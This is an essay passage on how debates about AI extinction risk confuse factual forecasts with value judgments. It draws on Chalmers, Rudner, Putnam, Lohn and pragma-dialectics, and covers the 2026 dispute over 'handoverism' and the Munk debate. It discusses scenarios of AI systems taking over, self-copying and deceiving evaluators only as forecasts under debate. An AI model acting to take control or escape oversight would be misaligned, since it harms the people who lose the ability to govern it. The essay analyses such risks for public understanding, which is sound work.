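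The uncertainty in Carlsmith's forecasts affected the total more than differences in values did. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood, and low and high figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. At exactly 10%, replacing 95% with 20% in the last premise because of different values would give 2.1%. This reduces the total by a factor of almost five, while mood changed it by up to a factor of ten.

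### Banning the word

Most people who argue about "doom" have not written out their premises, so it can be hard to tell whether they disagree about anything except a word. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a test in *Verbal Disputes*, starting with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go around the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. People who agree on both facts have nothing left to argue about except what "go around" means.

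To test whether a dispute is verbal, Chalmers bans the suspect word and asks the parties to state their disagreement in a sentence without it. The new sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the old one, but settling it should settle at least part of the original dispute. If the parties find such a sentence and really disagree about it, the dispute is about more than a word. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. When the two sides define the word differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own label, so "doom" would become doom₁ and doom₂.

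Suppose that one person says doom is likely and another says it is very unlikely. The first uses "doom" to mean that people permanently lose control of the world's affairs, and the second uses it to mean that everyone dies. They then stop using the word, and each gives a probability for each event.

| First person's answers | Second person's answers | What the dispute was about |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control 30%, extinction 2% | Loss of control 30%, extinction 2% | The word, unless they also differ over how bad a loss of control would be |
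| Loss of control 30%, extinction 2% | Loss of control 1%, extinction 0.1% | What will happen |

The exception in the first row is important because the two may agree on every probability, yet one may dread a loss of control while the other would hardly mind. Their disagreement is real, but it is about values, and the word "doom" made it sound like a disagreement about the future.

The word "safe" also contains a hidden value judgment. A company might call its chatbot safe while a patients' group denies it. If both agree that one medical answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, they disagree about whether that rate is acceptable, and more testing won't resolve the disagreement. If the company thinks the rate is one in 100,000 and the patients' group thinks it is one in 1,000, they should check a large sample of answers. They may need to apply the same test to "dangerously wrong", and Chalmers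 expects people to repeat it for any new word that causes trouble.

Chalmers gives two cautions. First, even a purely verbal dispute can have serious consequences when a word carries condemnation, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. If a law required companies to prevent "catastrophic" harm, the meaning of that word would determine what they had to do. Second, banning a very basic word may leave people with no way to express their disagreement, even if the disagreement isn't only about the word. For example, two people might agree on every detail of a world run by conscious machines but disagree about whether it is good. A dispute that remains when only words like "good" are left is probably the conflict of values that the participants were looking for.

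### How much evidence is enough

Suppose that a forecaster has removed every mixed term. According to the argument from *inductive risk*, which concerns the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, the forecaster still has to make value judgments. The American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version:

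1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, ethically speaking.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Rudner contrasts a drug that might contain a lethal dose of poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence before approving the drug than before approving the buckles. He also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

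The fourth premise can be made exact. Let q be the probability that a hypothesis is true, m the cost of accepting it if it is false, and n the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

(1 − q)m < qn,

that is, when q > m/(m + n). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability above 50% is enough. If wrongly accepting the hypothesis is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability must be above 99%. This is an action threshold for assertions, and it explains some odd exchanges about AI. Two people may both put extinction at 0.12%. One says that AI will not kill everyone, because 99.88% is sure enough for that person. The other wants 99.99% before saying so, and replies that it might. They sound opposed and have the same forecast.

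The obvious reply is that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let others decide what to do with those probabilities. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, argued this in 1956. He added that a single hypothesis bears on many decisions, and mistakes are more serious in some than in others, so no one threshold for acceptance could suit them all. The finding that an AI system cannot copy itself to other computers might matter little to a firm that uses it to sort invoices and a great deal to a government deciding whether to allow its release. The German philosopher Gregor Betz extended the reply in 2013, arguing that researchers who can't defend an exact probability can give a range, or say only that something is possible, and hedge until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt.

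Rudner anticipated the appeal to probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a value judgment. But a person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence, just as a person can be six feet tall without having measured. Publishing a number is different because it can mislead people. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, since they have to decide how to express their results and those decisions are public.

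Carlsmith's shifting estimate illustrates Steele's point. Someone whose estimate moves between 1% and 10% has to choose what to print. Printing 1% could lead readers to ignore a real danger, and printing 10% could frighten them into a serious mistake, so the writer will naturally consider which would be worse. Carlsmith printed about 5%, but also reported the whole range and noted that one might find the variation toward higher risk "especially worrying". Betz recommends reporting the range, which makes the choice of a single number much less important.

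But hedging makes an estimate less informative. "Between 0% and 100%" is beyond reasonable doubt but useless. Somebody has to decide how much precision to give up to avoid error, and AI extinction is so uncertain that few informative statements about it are beyond reasonable doubt. Betz's reply therefore works much better for a measured error rate than for a forecast about 2070.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists can't keep values out even when they weigh reasons and evidence. Her best-known example comes from a 2000 paper about dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A researcher who counts doubtful slides as cancer will tend to overstate the danger, and one who doesn't will tend to understate it. The choice comes before anyone calculates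 a probability, so reporting the probability doesn't undo it. Researchers who test AI face similar borderline cases when they decide whether a model's odd answer was an attempt to deceive or a plain error. They can publish the doubtful cases and calculate the result both ways to show readers how much the choice mattered, but they can't do this for every small choice in a long study.

Even so, inductive risk doesn't entitle people to believe whatever suits their values. As Douglas herself argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the consequences of a mistake can be a reason to demand more evidence, but they are never evidence themselves. People can reasonably want strong proof before dismissing the risk of extinction because extinction would be terrible, but that doesn't justify raising their estimate of its probability from 1% to 5%.

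### Putnam's objection

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, attacked the idea that every statement belongs either with facts or with values. His favorite example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) is the word "cruel", which a historian can use to describe a king and a critic can use to condemn him. The word can't be divided into a neutral part, "causes great suffering", and a disapproving part. Surgeons caused great suffering before there were anesthetics but were not cruel, and someone who gently talks a gifted child out of ever using her talent may be very cruel while causing no obvious pain. Putnam argues that a person has to understand what is wrong with cruel acts in order to pick them out.

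If Putnam is right, banning a mixed term will not always produce a neutral equivalent. Carlsmith's fifth premise may be an example. Have people lost power if they live comfortably and hold elections, but machines make every decision that matters? The answer depends on which decisions matter, so even the 5.4% is not completely free of values. But separating the questions only requires a question that people with different values can answer in the same sense, not an exact equivalent. Rosenberg and colleagues asked forecasters when AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, and noted that not every participant would necessarily see this as bad. "Power" is still vague in their question, but forecasters can predict machine power without disapproving of it.

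Putnam also argues that science itself depends on values such as simplicity and coherence, which help scientists choose between theories that fit the same data. Rudner had used a related idea from W. V. Quine, who held that choosing a conceptual scheme and stating a fact differ only in degree. Values of this kind divide forecasters of AI risk. The worried experts in the 2023 study gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps than the skeptics did, and no experiment can determine exactly how much weight such arguments deserve. But these values are standards for deciding what is true, and a person who trusts long arguments might dread their conclusion or look forward to it. Disagreement about such standards makes forecasts harder to reconcile, but it does not turn the forecasts into preferences about the future.

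Putnam accepted that people can distinguish facts from values when it is useful to do so. He objected to treating the distinction as a *dichotomy* that sorts every statement into one category or the other. Someone who wants to know whether two people disagree about how likely extinction is or about how bad it would be needs only the distinction, not the dichotomy.

### "Could happen" and "how confident are you"

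Forecasters can misunderstand one another even when values play no part. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn (2026) argues that people use "the probability of doom" for several different quantities. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. You might say the likelihood of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. Your confidence, on the evidence, that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one star among six sides. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because as many as four sides might have one.

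Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 *Plausibility*, one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn divides an expert's view of a catastrophe into three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and the ordinary probability is C/(C + N). For the die, C is 1/6 and N is 2/6, so the ordinary probability is again 1/3.

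Using the 2023 study's initial forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, Lohn shows that the two groups could have had exactly the same Belief.

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.85% | 25% |

These figures are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for them. If they were right, the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. "AI could kill everyone" and "there is little evidence that it will" would both be fair statements of the worried experts' view, though in public debate opposing sides usually make them. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and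 how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The questions are better than the arithmetic. In the worried experts' row, the 25% is a ratio of two tiny numbers, so raising C from 0.0005 to 0.001 would increase it to 40%. Combining experts' views is also a problem. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for combining them. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming and that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities.

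All of Lohn's quantities describe likelihood, but choosing which one to act on involves values. Suppose a precaution is to be taken if the likelihood of harm reaches 5%. Given the worried experts' figures, someone who wants proof of danger before restricting a technology would use the Belief of 0.05% and reject the precaution, while someone who wants proof of safety before permitting the technology would use the Plausibility of 99.85% and support the precaution. They differ about who should bear the burden of proof. Plausibility is a poor guide by itself, since it is close to 100% for almost any harm from something nobody understands yet.

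### What degree of separation survives

An estimate of AI risk can't be wholly free of values, because someone has to choose which outcomes to ask about, how to classify doubtful evidence and how far to hedge, and reasonable people will choose differently. But researchers can report most of these choices, which lets readers work out how different ones would have changed the estimate. Readers can't do this for many arguments about "doom" or "catastrophe", because the speakers have never said what event they mean.

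One way to check whether an estimate is free of values is to ask whether someone with opposite values could accept it and keep those values. A person who wants machines to succeed humanity can accept a 5.4% chance that humans lose power and still want that outcome. The same person can't accept that this loss is 95% likely to be an existential catastrophe without giving up some of their values, unless the disagreement was only about what the machines would be like. People's hopes and fears may still influence an estimate that passes this check, but that is a bias in the forecaster, which better methods of asking might reduce.

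Scientists alone can't supply the consensus on safety that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires. They might agree that the chance of losing control is below one in a million, but whether that is safe enough is a question for everyone who would bear the risk. This is a good reason for the statement's other condition, public support.

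## How debaters lose track of the claim in dispute

Two people who agree on what "doom" means can still argue past each other, because an ordinary sentence commits its speaker to several claims and a listener may answer any of them. In 1992 the communication scholar Sally Jackson named this range of targets the *disagreement space*: "the entire complex of reconstructible commitments" that listeners can work out from someone's words and may dispute. Schumann and Oswald explain in *Pragmatic perspectives on disagreement* (2024) that listeners can challenge what the speaker asserted, challenge a belief or an intention that the speaker took for granted, or object that the speaker shouldn't have raised the subject.

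Schumann and Oswald give the example of a brother and sister, Mark and Carrie, planning their father's birthday dinner. Mark wants to go to Luigi's because the food is homemade. If Carrie replies that Luigi's underpays its staff, Mark knows what he has to answer. If she instead asks, "Do you even know our father?", she may mean that their father dislikes Italian food or that he doesn't care whether it is homemade. If Mark guesses wrong, she can say she meant the other thing, which makes it harder for him to find out what they disagree about. Many popular replies to warnings about AI are vague in the same way. Someone who says "they're just selling software" may disbelieve the warning, distrust the people who give it, or both.

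A debater can fairly attack a commitment that an opponent hasn't stated. Jackson, in a 2018 article quoted in Jodi Schneider's *QOTD* (2018), describes arguing as a way for people to "drill down from disagreements" and find out how they came to hold incompatible positions. People sometimes discover where their own beliefs come from only when someone who doesn't share them asks. But this works only if both people know which commitment they are discussing.

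### One sentence and the replies to it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The word "should" makes the statement prescriptive, but signing it also committed the signatories to other claims.

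Critics have attacked most of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collected most of the replies in the table from the press. Some critics were answering warnings of this kind in general rather than this sentence.

| Commitment | Kind of claim | A reply that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| AI might cause human extinction | Empirical | Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim "very unlikely and speculative" |
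| The danger won't go away without deliberate effort | Empirical | Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would try to preserve them |
| Losing humanity to AI would be terrible | Evaluative | Richard Sutton urges people to prepare for succession by AI and not to fear it |
| Governments should treat this as a global priority | Prescriptive | Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention |
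| The signatories mean what they say | Empirical, about motives | Timnit Gebru sees such warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies |
| Warning the public does more good than harm | Empirical and evaluative | *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and lets a few technologists dominate the discussion |

Hardly anyone openly attacks the third commitment. Sutton's remark only comes close, because a person could welcome AI successors and still want humans to survive alongside them.

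The signatories gave no probability, which makes the first commitment hard to attack. A signatory who puts the risk at 0.12% can agree with Mitchell that extinction is very unlikely and still call it a global priority, because by Jones's arithmetic removing even that risk would be worth thousands of dollars per person. To refute this signatory, Mitchell would have to show that the risk is below the signatory's action threshold, or that nobody can reduce it. But Mitchell's claim directly contradicts a signatory who expects extinction. By leaving out the number, the drafters made it easier for people with very different forecasts to sign together, but left critics in Mark's position guessing what they were answering.

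### How an orderly discussion would go

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst of the University of Amsterdam developed *pragma-dialectics*, a theory that treats argument as an attempt to resolve a difference of opinion by testing a standpoint. Their model of an ideal argument, the *critical discussion*, has four stages:

1. In the confrontation stage, the parties discover that they disagree and identify the standpoint they disagree about.
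2. In the opening stage, they settle who will defend what, which rules they will follow and which facts they both accept.
3. In the argumentation stage, the defender gives arguments and the other party questions them.
4. In the concluding stage, they state the result. Either the defender withdraws the standpoint or the other party gives up the doubt.

The second stage also determines who has the burden of proof. A skeptic who tells A "you haven't shown that people will lose control" is only expressing doubt, so A alone has a standpoint to defend. If the skeptic instead says "people will stay in control," both have one to defend, which pragma-dialecticians call a mixed dispute. In public arguments about AI, people often assert confidently that nothing will go wrong and then, when asked for evidence, reply that the burden of proof lies with the other side.

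A television panel or an exchange of opinion columns usually starts at the third stage, with people giving arguments before anyone has established what they are arguing about. Two of the theory's rules prohibit the mistakes that result. Under the Standpoint Rule, people who attack a standpoint must attack the one the other party advanced. Under the Relevance Rule, people must defend a standpoint with arguments about that standpoint. If A predicts that people will lose control of AI, and B replies "the benefits are worth it" to deny that prediction, B breaks the Standpoint Rule, because A never said the benefits weren't worth it.

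*Standpoint confusion* occurs when one party defends a claim and the other attacks a different one, but both argue as if the claims were the same. The term isn't standard in pragma-dialectics, whose founders describe the fault as a breach of one of two rules. Logicians have an older name for part of it, *ignoratio elenchi*, which means proving something other than the point at issue. Both descriptions assign the fault to one person. But standpoint confusion can arise between two people who quote each other accurately and argue sensibly, so it differs from the straw man, which requires a deliberate or careless distortion.

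*Reasonable Non-Agreement In Critical Discussions* (2010) examines whether two people who follow all the rules of critical discussion can still end up disagreeing. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote that the rules are necessary for resolving a dispute but can't guarantee it. The Dutch philosopher Erik Krabbe argued in 2008 that anyone who follows them to the end must declare one party the winner. In a textbook case, two friends disagree about taking a holiday. One argues that they badly need to get away and the other that they have no money, and each accepts the other's argument as conclusive. The 2010 paper finds this incoherent, because two people who were really convinced by each other's arguments would have to swap standpoints, but it leaves the general question open.

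The holiday case makes more sense if neither argument is conclusive. The friends agree that they need a rest and that they are short of money, but disagree about how much hardship the rest is worth. By then they know that their dispute is evaluative and that checking their bank balance again won't settle it, which is useful even if they never agree.

### More than two sides

In the model of argument called a critical discussion, one person defends a standpoint and another questions it. The argumentation scholars Marcin Lewiński and Mark Aakhus have argued since 2014 that this model doesn't fit most public controversies. They call an argument among three or more parties with distinct positions a *polylogue*, and they object to the habit of breaking it up into separate two-sided disputes. In a later study they applied the idea to the controversy over fracking, where energy companies, regulators,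 residents and environmental groups did not divide into two sides.

Mismatches between claims and replies become more likely as more parties join a debate. Suppose each speaker can make an empirical, evaluative or prescriptive claim, and a reply is a mismatch if it is of a different kind. Two parties can then produce 12 mismatches, since either can make three kinds of claim and the other can give two kinds of wrong reply to each. The four camps in the AI debate can produce 72, because each can address three others. This count is crude, and some replies of a different kind are relevant, but the number of possible mismatches grows roughly with the square of the number of parties.

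Refuting one position also does less to settle a polylogue than a two-sided dispute. If two people disagree about whether a claim is true, refuting one proves the other right, but refuting one of four rival positions leaves three. Gebru and LeCun both reject the extinction warnings, but Gebru calls the systems faulty and unreliable, while LeCun expects machines to surpass people and remain under human control. Evidence that AI agents now work reliably for days would count against Gebru's reason but not LeCun's. A speaker who offers that evidence to "the skeptics" will hear LeCun's supporters say they never doubted that agents could do this, and may conclude that the skeptics have changed their position.

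### When listeners hear a forecast as a wish

On November 25, 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported on a debate inside the AI company Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think that humanity "will — and in many cases should" safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. This view combines a forecast ("will") with a recommendation ("should"), and a person can hold either without the other. But Mills opens the article with only the recommendation, that humanity "should surrender some decision-making power", and the headline was about "surrendering human free will".

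Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X the same day, "No, I do not believe that we should 'surrender human free will'," and called it absurd to suggest otherwise. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its reporting and said the article "speaks for itself". Both could be right, because Mills attributed the "will and should" view to some employees, while Amodei denied personally holding a stronger view. Whether those employees hold the weaker view is a question of fact. Amodei's denial doesn't bear on it, and neither does his accusation that rival executives repeat slogans about human control for commercial and political advantage.

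Mills also attributed views to Amodei directly, however, and cited four earlier remarks as evidence.

| Amodei's remark | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| AI systems will lead research laboratories and give orders to humans (2024) | Forecast |
| In one possible future economy, AI systems would decide how to distribute resources (2024) | Possibility |
| Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first (2026) | Conditional recommendation |
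| Where lives or safety are at stake, people should want to hand decisions to AI (2026) | Recommendation |

The first two remarks give little support to the claim that Amodei wants a handover. The last one gives it limited support, so Mills did not simply mistake a forecast for a wish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address the earlier remarks. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, the post did distinguish handing governance to AI, which Amodei called "a terrible idea", from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), adds that Amodei considers more autonomy in such tasks "clearly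 desirable in many cases".

So the dispute involved two ambiguities, one between "will" and "should" and one between performing a task and governing. Resolving the first would not resolve the second. A car that brakes by itself does not govern anyone, but a system that decides which patients get treatment or when to fire a weapon is harder to classify. People who agree that AI should never govern could still disagree about such systems.

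In the same article, Mills describes executives at other companies as divided over free will and reports Elon Musk's view that people will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives. Musk's view is a forecast and doesn't show whether he would mind that outcome, though his support for technology to help human brains keep up with machines suggests that he would.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, separated the empirical claim from the evaluative one in an October lecture at Harvard. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over from humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "is not consensus because people agree it is good", but because they share an intuition that it is inevitable. Ball rejected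 both the forecast and the outcome, for different reasons. He disputed the forecast by arguing that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now than there is, though he admitted that companies run by AI might yet prove the skeptics wrong. His objection to the outcome was a statement of attitude: "I despise the silent consensus." He later told Mills that the people who expect a handover "don't always think it's good. Some people do."

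*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed builder of AI at a large company who expected people to end up under the rule of a hopefully benevolent AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence, and he feared extinction more. He seems to rank human control first, benevolent rule by AI second and extinction last, and to believe that human control is no longer possible. If asked whether he supported a handover, he could honestly say yes, meaning that he prefers it to extinction, or no, meaning that he would rather have neither. Persuading him that people can still stop superintelligence might change his advice without changing any of his values.

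The new word "handoverism" obscures the difference between expecting humanity to hand control to AI and thinking it should. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI, so someone who expects a handover and dreads it would count as a handoverist. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses the word only for the belief that humanity should do so. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes people who might support a handover only as the alternative to extinction.

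Williams argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, whatever Amodei says now. In Jackson's terms, Williams is reconstructing a commitment. A critic may do this, the speaker may contest it, and readers can check the reconstruction against the texts. Other critics answered different claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, grants that most AI companies know handover is unwanted but argues that they have no better plan. Whether their plans would end in a handover anyway is an empirical question, which an executive can't answer by denying that they want one. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no public ever voted to build such machines. This is a fair challenge to Amodei's statement in the same post that democratic processes should govern AI, but it is irrelevant to whether Amodei wants AI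 to rule. Within ten days, Amodei's denial had drawn replies to at least three claims, and a reader who followed only the headlines would have taken them all for one argument about free will.

People often leave their values unstated, so listeners have to infer them, and some evidence suggests that listeners infer bad ones when the speaker brings bad news. Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported eleven experiments in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019). In one, participants learned the result of a random drawing from someone who had no influence over it. Those who got bad news found that person less likable than those who got good news. They did not dislike bystanders in the same way, and further studies found that the effect was distinct from disliking people for saying things one disagrees with. The effect was stronger when the bad news was unexpected. Participants who disliked the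 messenger more also tended to suspect bad motives, and the dislike weakened when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well. John and colleagues suggest that people try to make sense of chance events partly by blaming someone nearby.

These messengers were all innocent, and none was forecasting anything about AI, so the findings are a better guide to how people hear an independent forecaster than to how they hear an executive who predicts that machines will take over while building them. Suspicion of the executive may be reasonable. The last finding suggests that an independent forecaster could reduce suspicion simply by saying "I hope I'm wrong" along with the prediction.

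### When a claim about priorities replaces a refutation

In the newspaper interview where Mitchell called the extinction claim unlikely, she added that focusing on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". These are separate standpoints, and Mitchell can hold both. The confusion begins when someone offers the second as a reason to believe the first. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, reconstruct the "distraction argument" from press articles as follows:

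1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they press for self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

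Every line of the argument could be true even if AI were on course to kill everyone, because the argument is about the effects of talking about that risk and its conclusion doesn't forecast what AI will do. The other two popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct have the same gap. In the argument from human frailty, the premise is that curbing recklessness and malice would also curb existential risk, and the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The other argument lists checkpoints at which people could intervene, such as whether to build a superintelligence at all or give it weapons, and its conclusion is that humans have the ability to prevent disaster. But people don't always use the abilities they have, as with the many smokers who could quit and don't. So these three arguments, which are among the best known against worrying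 about extinction from AI, can all succeed without showing that it is unlikely. This is true at least for these versions, which Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute to any particular critic.

The distraction argument is a claim about priorities, so it needs a separate answer. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for its first premise. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings do. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries, usually by playing risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't zero-sum and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction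 increased.

These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is the comparison the argument depends on. Newsom might have signed more bills, or fewer. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs may be real. For example, cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data might help people whom AI harms now, but some accounts of existential risk would imply that it would not reduce the risk of extinction.

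A better version of the argument gives up any claim to refute the forecast and states the trade-off openly:

1. Legislators have limited time, so an hour on extinction is an hour less for present harms.
2. At present, an hour on present harms does more good.
3. So legislators should move time from extinction to present harms.

Let h be the harm that an extra hour on present problems prevents, e the amount by which an extra hour on extinction lowers its probability, and L the loss if extinction happens. Moving an hour to present harms is worthwhile when

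h > eL.

This condition does not include p, the probability of extinction. Someone who puts p at 20% but thinks legislators can do nothing useful about it yet would set e at zero and accept the argument. Someone who puts p at 0.12% but knows of a simple rule that would remove half of the risk might reject it. p matters only as an upper limit on e, because nobody can remove more risk than there is. A very low forecast therefore supports the claim about priorities, but debaters get the argument backward when they use that claim to support a low forecast. People worried about extinction can make the reverse mistake when they answer a complaint about biased hiring software by saying that AI may kill everyone, which does not show that the software is fair.

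In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested one empirical premise of the argument. They ran three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

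This is good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about bias or misinformation. But legislators have limited time, even if people can always worry about one more thing. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from seeing years of coverage. The experiments don't measure how legislators, journalists or research funders divide their time and money, so the better version of the argument, which is about those choices, remains untested.

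### When one motion contains several claims

On June 22, 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, the Munk Debates in Toronto asked an audience to vote on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Mitchell and LeCun against. The organizers had completed part of the confrontation and opening stages by fixing a standpoint and assigning sides. But the standpoint contained at least three claims: that people may build machines they can't control, that they will fail to prevent the consequences, and that the chance of this is large enough to count as a threat.

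Bengio and Tegmark mainly defended the last claim. They argued that nobody could rule out disaster, that AI was advancing faster than Bengio had expected, and that such uncertainty called for caution, without claiming to know that disaster was coming. Mitchell attacked the first claim, arguing that people were very unlikely to build uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future and that earlier researchers had wrongly thought themselves close to human-level machines. LeCun attacked the second. He expected very capable machines but thought nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous one without knowing how to control it. Mitchell and LeCun thus disagreed about how capable AI would become, and a listener convinced by Mitchell did not need LeCun's argument, because there would be no such machine to control.

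LeCun's argument also shows that "poses a threat" has two meanings. It can refer to the danger without precautions or to the danger that remains with them. A river that would flood a town without its levee poses a threat in the first sense, but not in the second if the levee is good. LeCun denied that AI was a threat in the second sense. Bengio and Tegmark could have agreed that careful engineers might control a superintelligence and still have called it a threat in the first sense, as a reason to make sure the engineers were careful. Tegmark repeatedly asked the other side for probabilities, and a separate probability for each sense would have shown how far apart the four debaters were.

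Mitchell also made the distraction argument, that talk of existential threats takes energy away from real problems. This was irrelevant to the motion as worded, since a threat can be real and still attract too much attention. But many people in the hall may have been deciding whether the world should talk about AI as an existential threat, an important question that the organizers hadn't asked.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The final vote moved a few points toward the opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, who won under the usual rule that the side gaining the most support wins. The voting page failed to load for at least one audience member at the end, so the final count may have left out others too. Even with an accurate count, a shift of that size doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. If one in ten people on each side had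 switched sides, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6% because the supporters had more people to lose.

The first vote is ambiguous as well. Suppose people voted yes only if they accepted all three claims, and 67% accepted each claim. The vote for the motion could then have been anywhere from 1%, if 99% of voters rejected exactly one claim, to 67%, if the same 33% rejected all three. A no vote also counts the same whether the voter thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy or expects it within ten years and trusts engineers to control it. Those two voters would want very different things from a government and would react in opposite ways to news that such a machine had arrived.

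## Straw men in arguments about AI risk

A critic who uses a *straw man* misstates an opponent's view and then attacks the misstatement. If A says that people may well lose control of AI, and B replies that only a fool expects robots to enslave everyone by next year, B has refuted something A never said, which breaks the Standpoint Rule. In arguments about AI risk, critics sometimes also change the kind of claim, presenting a forecast as a wish, so the speaker has to defend wanting something they only predicted.

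### Three straw men and an iron man

*Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) distinguishes three forms of straw man and adds an opposite, the *iron man*, which improves a view instead of weakening it.

| Form | What the speaker does | Aikin and Casey's example |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man proper | Distorts what the opponent said | One philosopher suggests amending a system of job interviews, and another objects to "completely abandoning" it |
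| Weak man | Refutes the opponent's weakest argument and implies that the others fail too | A critic of the local-food movement disputes the fuel it saves and ignores its other reasons |
| Hollow man | Invents a silly view and gives it to vague opponents | A columnist imagines the private thoughts of "some left-wing men" |
| Iron man | Replaces a poor argument with a better one | A teacher turns a student's vague complaint about John Rawls into a serious objection |

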